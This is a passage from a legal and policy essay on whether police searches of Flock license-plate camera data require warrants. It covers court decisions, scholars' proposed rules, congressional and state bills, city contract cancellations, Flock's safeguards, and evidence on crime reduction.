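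Counting only the defendant's records also leaves out everyone else's. At the second step in *Chatrie*, police received two hours of data on nine people, about 540 readings in all, and charged only one of them. The officer in *Martin* had 2,500 photographs to go through before he found the right car. Judges count the defendant's records because the defendant is the only person in court who can object.

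### Kerr's case for only two rules

Kerr argued in his lecture that courts have only two coherent choices. They can treat every use of Flock's records as a search, or they can hold that police never conduct a search by using cameras on public roads. He expects most people to prefer a rule between the two, but said "there's no middle ground," according to Stanford Law School.

The first rule follows from *Chatrie*. If the system's capability is what matters, a query that returns one photograph should be treated the same as one that returns 500. The second follows from *Knotts*. If drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, even a thousand photographs of them there reveal nothing private. Courts continue to reach results close to the second rule. *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera* (Frank, 2026) reported in November that an Ohio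 court had decided police don't need warrants for plate-reader data.

One possible compromise would depend on the number of cameras. Kerr objects, in Stanford Law School's summary, that police would stay just under the limit. If the limit were 100 cameras per town, a town could install 99 and share its records with a neighbor that had also installed 99.

The number of cameras is also a poor measure of what they reveal. Four cameras on two bridges are enough to capture every car that drives onto Cape Cod. Norfolk's 75 camera clusters average only one for every 23 miles of road, yet about 79 percent of trips in the drivers' simulation passed at least one. A judge would have to consider where the cameras are, and the conclusion could change whenever a city moved one.

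Another compromise would let police look at individual sightings but treat combining them as a search. Kerr thinks this would be very hard to apply, because good detectives have always connected information. Suppose one officer sees a car outside a warehouse at nine and another sees it at a motel at ten. Neither has conducted a search. If comparing notes turns their observations into one, a court needs to explain why and say how many sightings it takes.

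Kerr has long made this argument. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), written around the time of *Jones*, he asked how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search and whether courts should add different kinds of surveillance together. In his *Chatrie* brief, Kerr (2026) also argued that courts should not rely on how short a period the data covers. Kagan asked in a footnote whether police who could get a few hours of data without a warrant would get twice as much when federal and state officers were both investigating. The question is even harder to answer for Flock's network, which connects thousands of agencies.

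Kerr may still refine the argument. In October, he wrote in Reason that he would probably turn the second half of the lecture into a short essay.

### Could judges write a rule in the middle?

Despite saying there is "no middle ground," Kerr concedes that judges could draw a line. "You can craft a rule, but it's just an uncomfortable judicial rule," he said. He objects to how judges would justify the line, but the Supreme Court has drawn uncomfortable lines before. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), it held that someone arrested without a warrant should generally get a judge's ruling on probable cause within 48 hours. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), it held that police may try again to question a suspect who had asked for a lawyer, once the suspect has been out of custody for 14 days. The justices chose these numbers, which are not in the Constitution, because police need to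 know what they may do.

Police could exploit those limits too, by holding someone for 47 hours, but the limits still help because 47 hours in jail is better than two weeks. Similarly, if officers responded to a limit on plate searches by looking at fewer days of travel, drivers would have more privacy than they do now.

Kerr's scholarship offers some support for a compromise. He has argued that judges tend to adjust the Fourth Amendment when technology upsets the old balance between privacy and police power. Before plate readers, police could watch an intersection or follow a car for an afternoon, but they could rarely reconstruct where a stranger had driven for the past month. A rule that required a warrant only for the last of these would restore that balance better than either extreme. Kerr could reply that even if this result is desirable, it is hard to explain in a judicial opinion.

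*Chatrie* makes the explanation harder, but a lower court could still confine Kagan's refusal to set a minimum period to phones, which go indoors.

Michael Benza, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, thinks Flock's cameras are probably constitutional when police use them narrowly but raise more serious privacy concerns when they track people broadly, according to the university's *Are Flock cameras next?* (2026). Most people would probably agree with him, but a judge would have to define "narrowly."

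### Tokson's argument for requiring warrants

Tokson is much closer to Kerr's first rule. He argues that recent decisions point toward holding warrantless use of the cameras unconstitutional. He emphasizes that plate readers can track vehicles across wide areas and could put public roads under nearly constant surveillance. He also notes the many reports of officers using them to stalk women. Those cases are a good argument for involving a judge. An officer who wants to follow a former girlfriend can easily type a false reason into a search form, but would have to lie under oath to get a warrant.

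Tokson's earlier work helps explain why he thinks plate searches go too far. In *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2020), he argued that the Supreme Court's decisions mostly reflect three factors: how intimate the place or thing is, how much information police seek, and how much the surveillance costs them. The low cost of plate searches counts most against them, since a query takes seconds, while intimacy counts least because cameras photograph only the outside of a car. The amount of information depends on the query, so the factors support requiring a warrant for Alaniz's search much more clearly than for a glance at one photograph.

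A judge who weighed those factors would not have to choose a number of cameras or days. But officers would have trouble predicting the result, which is already the main problem with the Massachusetts test in *McCarthy*.

Others reach a similar conclusion by arguing that drivers can't opt out, as Brownlee's lawyers did in Texas. Coin Center's *Flock Is Different* adds that the law requires drivers to display a license plate. But that requirement doesn't make the plate private, since plates are meant to be read.

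*Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, would draw the line much earlier. It argues that Flock's software conducts a search, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it closely analyzes a car to produce a signature that links its sightings, even if police never run a query. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* gives this argument some support, because he quoted an 1828 dictionary that defined searching as looking something over "for the purpose of finding something."

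The definition is too broad to settle the matter. An officer who walks through a parking lot looking for a stolen Honda is also looking over cars to find something, and few people think that requires a warrant. A court that adopted the ordinary meaning would still have to decide which searches were unreasonable, which would raise most of the same questions about time and scale.

### Four searches

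Besides Kerr's two rules, the main candidates are limits on the number of cameras, the number of records police obtain, and the period they search. The rules are easier to compare when applied to particular searches.

Almost any rule should allow a hot-list alert for a stolen car. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court said that a car thief has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the stolen car. The thief therefore could not object even if every use of Flock were a search. The owner presumably wants the car found. The software also checks every other passing plate, but officers learn nothing about the cars that don't match. The Court reasoned similarly in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), when it held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search because it could reveal only contraband.

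The answer is less obvious if police put a suspect's own car on the list and leave it there for a month. A time limit could cover this if judges counted the days an alert stayed active.

A detective might check **one camera for the hour of a robbery**. The average Flock camera logs about 230 vehicles an hour, and the detective would see each one once or twice, on a road where anyone could have seen it. Limits on the number of cameras, the number of records or the period searched would all allow this without a warrant. So would a rule that observing cars on public roads is never a search.

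Under the rule that every use is a search, the detective would need a warrant or an exception. That seems excessive, particularly because a shopkeeper across the street could voluntarily hand over video of the same cars. The ruling in *Carpenter* also didn't restrict conventional security cameras. The best argument for requiring a warrant is that the request resembles the geofence in *Chatrie*, which also began with a robbery and a time. But that geofence included a church, and police then followed nine people's phones beyond it, neither of which is possible with a single camera. The detective could probably get a warrant anyway, because a camera near a robbery is quite likely to have photographed the getaway car. The practical drawback of requiring one would be delay.

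**A "dark SUV with rear bumper damage."** Kerr's example is the hardest of the four because the police have a description but no plate. The search could return many results, as one did in *Martin*, but most of the drivers might appear only once. A limit on the number of records per car would allow this search, even though it exposes far more people than Alaniz's did.

A limit based on time would work somewhat better. Looking for the SUV in one town on the night of a burglary is much like asking patrol officers whether they saw it. Looking for it in several states over a month could produce long records of many innocent drivers' movements. The limit should apply again when an officer picks one SUV and looks up its plate, because that second query can turn a single sighting into a travel history. Jackson objected to this kind of choice in *Chatrie*, where police decided for themselves whose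 phones to follow further.

Every candidate rule except "never on public roads" could require a warrant for a month-long query across several states. But under a limit on the number of records, the need for a warrant would depend on how many sightings the query returned, which an officer can't know beforehand. Two officers could enter the same request for two different cars, with the same lack of suspicion, and one might get 50 sightings while the other got three. Only the first would have conducted a Fourth Amendment search. Kagan ruled out this kind of hindsight for phones, quoting an older decision that a search is "good or bad when it starts."

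A time limit avoids that problem, because an officer can know which dates a query covers before running it. Of the compromises, it produces the most sensible results in the four examples. It would still need rules to stop officers from running one short query after another, or asking a colleague in another agency to run the next one.

Choosing the number of days is the bigger difficulty. The obvious precedent is *Carpenter*, which held that obtaining seven days of phone records was enough to count as a search. If police could look at six days of plate records without a warrant, they would get about ten sightings at Kyle's rate, 13 at Arrington's and 19 at Schmidt's. Six days is also easily enough time to drive from eastern Oklahoma to the California border and back, which takes at least 30 hours. Alaniz could probably have seen most of Kyle's trip within that limit, including the quick turnaround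 that made him suspicious. Only a limit of a day or two would have hidden the trip from him, and even that would not protect someone who had driven to a clinic that morning.

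## What cities, lawmakers and Flock have done

Legislators can set a time limit on plate searches without deriving it from the Constitution, and many were trying to do so before Judge Hill ruled in *Kyle*. Most of the bills, canceled contracts and policy changes at Flock came before October 2026, so they were not responses to her decision.

### Bills in Congress

In May 2026, Representatives Scott Perry, a Republican, and Chuy García, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to the federal highway bill that would ban the use of plate readers for anything except collecting tolls. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and more than 40 other organizations supported it. The Auto Wire (2026) pointed out that the proposal relied on federal transportation money, which states almost never turn down.

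By late September, House members had introduced at least four bills, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Senators introduced two more around the time of the ruling.

| Sponsor | Main effect | Exceptions reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Tim Burchett (R) | Bans federal agencies from buying or running systems that track people by plate, face or other biometrics | None |
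| Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | Ties some transportation money to state bans on plate readers | Tolls, stolen vehicles, missing people |
| Rep. Thomas Massie (R) | Bars federal money for the cameras or their data | Tolls, border security |
| Rep. Keith Self (R) | Restricts federal money and requires a warrant for federal use of state and local Flock data | Emergencies |
| Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Requires written approval for each search and deletion after 10 days | Data in active investigations |
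| Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) | Bans federal use and ties federal aid to local bans | Tolls |

Massie's bill would also require agencies to remove or shut down federally funded cameras within 180 days, according to Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems*.

Only Self's bill is reported to require a warrant, and only for federal use. It would not normally cover a county deputy's search, but it might have covered Alaniz's because of his reported role on a federal drug task force.

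### The Senate hearing

Hawley opened an investigation of Flock in August 2026 and led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on September 23, eight days before the ruling. He invited the chief executives of Flock and three other surveillance companies, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, but none testified. Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said Congress should take the lead in balancing privacy and security.

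Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, testified that police had wrongly accused her of causing a fatal crash. A Flock camera had photographed her car three miles away, according to *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026). Her car was the same model police were looking for. She spent 13 days in jail, more than three in solitary confinement, according to *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026).

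Smalley wrote that the Flock data was wrong, but the other accounts suggest that the camera photographed the right car and police drew the wrong conclusion from it. A more accurate plate reader would not have prevented that mistake. A warrant requirement might not have prevented it either, because a judge might also have considered a car of the right model a few miles from the crash fairly persuasive evidence.

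Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice asked Congress to adopt rules like those in his organization's model bill. The bill would usually require officials to get a warrant before searching historical location data, and would limit how long they keep the data and how they share it. Whitney called the warrant requirement "the bare minimum" and said none of the proposed limits would stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car. His claim is plausible for hot-list alerts, which don't require stored history. It is less clear for a kidnapping in which police know the car and want to see where it went the day before, unless the emergency exception applies.

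Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer, told the senators that Flock did not store its data securely enough, though he thought it had recently begun to take the problem more seriously. He wanted independent security tests for companies that sell surveillance systems to governments. Republican Senator Katie Britt said that in Alabama she had seen cameras help save people in danger and had also seen officers abuse the technology.

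### Hawley's bill and the Ban Flock Act

Hawley announced his Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30. Besides the approval rule and the 10-day limit, it would require supervisors to audit searches, ban facial recognition in plate-reader networks, and stop companies and local governments from selling or giving the data to private parties.

The 10-day limit would have done little to hide Kyle's trip, since even a six-day limit would probably have left most of it visible. The approval rule might have helped more, because Alaniz would have had to explain his interest in a California plate to someone else. But that person would probably be a colleague, who has more reason than a judge to do a deputy a favor.

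The bill would also exempt driver data from public-records requests, which would keep a stalker from using one to get someone's travel history from a city. But if the exemption also covered the logs of officers' searches, it could hide misuse, which reporters have used those logs to discover.

Sanders, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the Ban Flock Act on October 2, the day after Hill ruled. They had almost certainly drafted it before they saw her opinion. Ocasio-Cortez called the spread of the cameras "unconscionable" in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026).

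According to *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026), the bill would bar federal agencies from using plate readers or their data and let people sue the federal government for violating their privacy with them. State and local governments could not buy the cameras with federal money. They could also lose aid from several departments, including Justice, Transportation, and Health and Human Services, unless they had a law or policy prohibiting plate readers. Despite its name, the bill would not directly ban local police or private companies from using the readers. It also leaves room for Congress to later allow police to use them for a specific purpose, with limits such as deleting data after 48 hours.

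Under the aid condition, as Ludwig describes it, a town that had never owned a plate reader could still lose money for failing to prohibit them. The condition might be unconstitutional. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money to encourage a higher drinking age. But in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding. Medicaid money comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, so if the bill's condition covered the program, there would be a serious risk of a court striking it down.

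The ACLU's Marlow welcomed the interest from both parties but said only a ban would fully protect people. Hawley's bill would probably attract more votes from Republicans who usually support the police, while the Sanders bill would do much more to reduce the number of cameras.

By November 10, members of Congress were supporting at least nine bills on plate readers, and the ruling had added urgency, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). There is little other evidence that *Kyle* changed any votes. Neither chamber appears to have passed any of the bills by early December. Any that don't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

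### State limits on keeping and sharing data

States have done much more than Congress, though their laws differ widely. By September 2025, 23 states had laws on plate readers, according to SlashGear's *This US State Wants To Put A Leash On License Plate Camera*.

New Hampshire has the strictest retention limit. Police must destroy a plate record within three minutes unless it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a car in a missing-person or wanted-person bulletin. Alerts still work under this limit, but detectives have almost nothing to search later, as would also be true of the 24-hour limit that some San Jose drivers want.

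Virginia's 2025 law lets police keep records for 21 days. Officers may search them for a criminal investigation only if they reasonably suspect that someone has committed a crime. They may also search for missing or endangered people and victims of human trafficking. The law doesn't require a warrant or any suspicion of the driver, so a detective investigating a burglary could look up a possible witness. Still, Alaniz's query would probably have violated the law, because he had no crime to investigate when he typed in the plate.

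It is hard to tell whether officers follow such a rule when the recorded reason is just a word or two. In April 2026, nine months after the law took effect, an investigation cited by Reason magazine found that police in Virginia often searched plate data for vague reasons.

Illinois law forbids agencies to share plate data for investigations of a person's immigration status or of lawful abortions, and requires out-of-state police to promise in writing not to use it for those purposes. In 2025, state officials said an audit had found that Flock broke state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Drivers could hardly have discovered this themselves, so the law depended on the state checking Flock's conduct.

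Some proposals would add a warrant requirement. A Michigan bill would require police to delete plate-reader data after 14 days and get a warrant to use it for anything except active criminal investigations and missing-person cases, according to Michigan Public's *Bipartisan push grows for stricter rules on license plate reader cameras* (2026). The warrant requirement would add little protection, because judges issue search warrants on evidence of a crime, and police with that evidence would usually have an active criminal investigation, which the bill exempts. In practice, the requirement would mainly stop searches unrelated to a crime.

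Ban the Cams' *Proposed Privacy Bill Would Limit Data Sharing From Plate Readers, Flock Cameras* (2026) describes a Connecticut bill that would restrict out-of-state sharing and the use of plate data for immigration enforcement or investigations of reproductive health care, with exceptions such as for a warrant. In Colorado, State Senator Judy Amabile expanded her bill on historical location data to cover drones and other technologies, Boulder Reporting Lab reported. That would make it harder for police to replace a restricted camera with an unrestricted one. A bill published by the Iowa Legislature would go furthest, prohibiting government agencies from using plate readers or receiving plate data from anyone else, and giving them 30 days to destroy the data they had.

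### Cities that ended their contracts

Tokson wrote in November 2026 that more than 80 cities had canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts. The ACLU (2026) had earlier counted more than 55 localities that ended contracts with Flock by July 7. Cancellations after that date may explain the difference, but Tokson's count also includes contracts with other companies and contracts that cities let expire.

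The eighty departures equal less than 2 percent of the 4,800 police agencies Flock advertises as connected. That count also overstates how many cities gave up the technology, because Smalley reported that some police departments replaced Flock with another plate-reader company, sometimes one with very similar practices.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned off its 16 Flock cameras in late October 2025 while officials considered whether to keep them. Flock technicians then installed two more without the city's knowledge, and Cambridge ended its contract in December. By then, the city's main complaint was that it could not trust Flock to follow instructions, a separate issue from whether searches of the data were constitutional. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, also recently found 14 Flock cameras that they had not known about or issued permits for.

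Gougherty noted that El Paso County, Colorado, also decided to stop using Flock, but Axios had reported that decision by October 1, the day of Hill's ruling. In Elk Grove, California, which has about 90 plate readers, residents were already pressing the city council to cancel its Flock contract in early September, before *Kyle* gave them a new argument. They say outside agencies made the overwhelming majority of searches of the city's data.

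The Tulsa County Sheriff's Office does not appear to have announced any change in how deputies search plate records, and no other agency appears to have publicly adopted a warrant rule because of the ruling. This is not very surprising, since the decision came from one trial judge and prosecutors may still hope to overturn it. A department could also have told officers to write better reasons for their searches without announcing it.

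### What Flock changed

Flock began tightening its rules more than a year before *Kyle*, mostly after reporters or public officials found a problem. In May 2025, 404 Media revealed that local police were searching Flock on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Flock then stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, and said it had added a tool that blocks prohibited searches as officers make them (Cox, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*).

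In August 2025, Flock paused its cooperation with federal law enforcement. It had said that it had no federal contracts, then admitted to running a pilot program with two Homeland Security agencies. In the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025), the lawyer Michael Soyfer said the pause would "do very little" to protect people. Federal agents had also obtained data by asking local officers to run searches for them, and pausing the pilot did not stop that.

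A tool that blocks bad searches has a similar weakness because it can't easily detect a false reason, though it can stop an officer who honestly enters a forbidden reason or works for a forbidden agency. The case codes Flock has promised to require should make lying riskier, but only if supervisors check them against the case files.

On December 2, 2026, Flock announced more safeguards and cut 391 jobs, or 28 percent of its staff, which implies that its workforce fell from about 1,400 to about 1,000. Sachs (2026), in *Flock announces layoffs, nearly 400 positions gone*, reported that the company called 2026 its most challenging year. In *An Important Update on Our Team*, Flock Safety blamed slower growth than it had expected and said it would concentrate on drones, "responsible LPR" and community safety. Public opposition may well have hurt sales, but there is no good reason to attribute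 the cuts to one trial judge's decision, since they came only two months after *Kyle* and growth had been slow for the year as a whole.

Some critics don't believe Flock's promises. S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York group that opposes surveillance, called the company's safeguards a "crisis PR stunt" and condemned its new AI tools. That description seems a little unfair when applied to the shorter default retention period, since deleted data can't be misused. But Flock can change its rules again, and most of the safeguards leave the final decision to its customers.

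In September 2026, security researcher Joshua Michael published a map showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras, though the company reports 120,000. He said he got the locations after finding an access token exposed on Flock's website. According to Michael, Flock sent him a letter threatening to sue, told its customers that he was a malicious actor and said it had notified law enforcement. Even if he was wrong to use the token, exposing it is the kind of security failure that Jordan had warned senators about.

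### Officers who misused the cameras

On September 23, the day of the Senate hearing, authorities arrested five Indianapolis police officers who had allegedly used Flock to track people they knew. Some had run dozens of searches and others hundreds. Smalley wrote that dozens of cases of similar misuse had been documented nationwide, and Figueroa cited a Washington Post investigation of officers who had used the cameras to stalk former girlfriends.

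Officers made other disputed searches as part of their work. A Texas sheriff used Flock data to look for a woman who had had an abortion, according to the ACLU. Cox wrote that California police had used the system to investigate an immigration protest and that officers nationwide had searched it in connection with the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. In a company webinar, Flock had taught police how to monitor those protesters.

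These cases call for different safeguards. An officer who stalks a former partner is already breaking department policy, so audits and criminal charges can help. A sheriff who openly searches for a woman because of an abortion may have his department's full support. Audits would not stop him, but a state law limiting the permitted reasons for a search could, and so could a judge who refused a warrant.

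The few dozen known cases are a tiny fraction of the searches police run, but they are a minimum, because people seldom learn that an officer has looked them up. The Indianapolis officers allegedly made up to hundreds of searches each, which suggests nobody was checking the logs very closely at first.

### Evidence on car theft and solved crimes

In the previous year, the cameras had helped California police catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers and locate dozens of stolen cars, according to CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026). They also helped imprison a man who had set wildfires. Tokson noted that defenders of the cameras also cite studies suggesting that they reduce car theft, but his source for their value in solving other crimes is a trade article about seven cases. Such examples show that plate readers can be useful, but not how often they are or whether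 police would have solved the cases anyway.

The best way to test whether plate readers reduce crime is to assign them to places at random. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University did this in a federally funded experiment published in 2011. They chose 30 areas in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, where car theft and related crimes were common, and sent patrol cars with plate readers to half of them. They found no significant drop in car theft or in crime generally.

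The experiment's design was strong, but the technology was very different from Flock's. Officers used a few readers on patrol cars to look for stolen vehicles, and could not search a national network to find out where a suspect had been. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that occasional patrols with plate readers don't deter thieves, but it provides little evidence of how well Flock helps detectives solve crimes.

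Flock made a much bigger claim in 2024, that police used its technology to solve 10 percent of reported crimes in the United States. Its employees did the study behind the figure, using data from police departments that were its customers. Johnny Nhan, a criminologist at Texas Christian University who had helped oversee the work, later told 404 Media that the police data was too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. Even with perfect data, the figure would count every solved case in which police used Flock, including those they would have solved without it.

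Claims that car thefts fell after a town installed cameras need similar caution. Car thefts fell by about 17 percent nationwide in 2024, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, so a town that installed cameras at the end of 2023 would probably have seen a drop anyway. A useful study would compare the town with similar towns that had no cameras, and test whether thieves had moved to neighboring towns.

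Neither the Virginia experiment nor Flock's study measured how many crimes police would fail to solve if they needed a warrant for historical searches. That number is probably much smaller than the number they solve with plate readers, because many of those cases begin with an alert for a stolen car or with a suspect for whom police could get a warrant.
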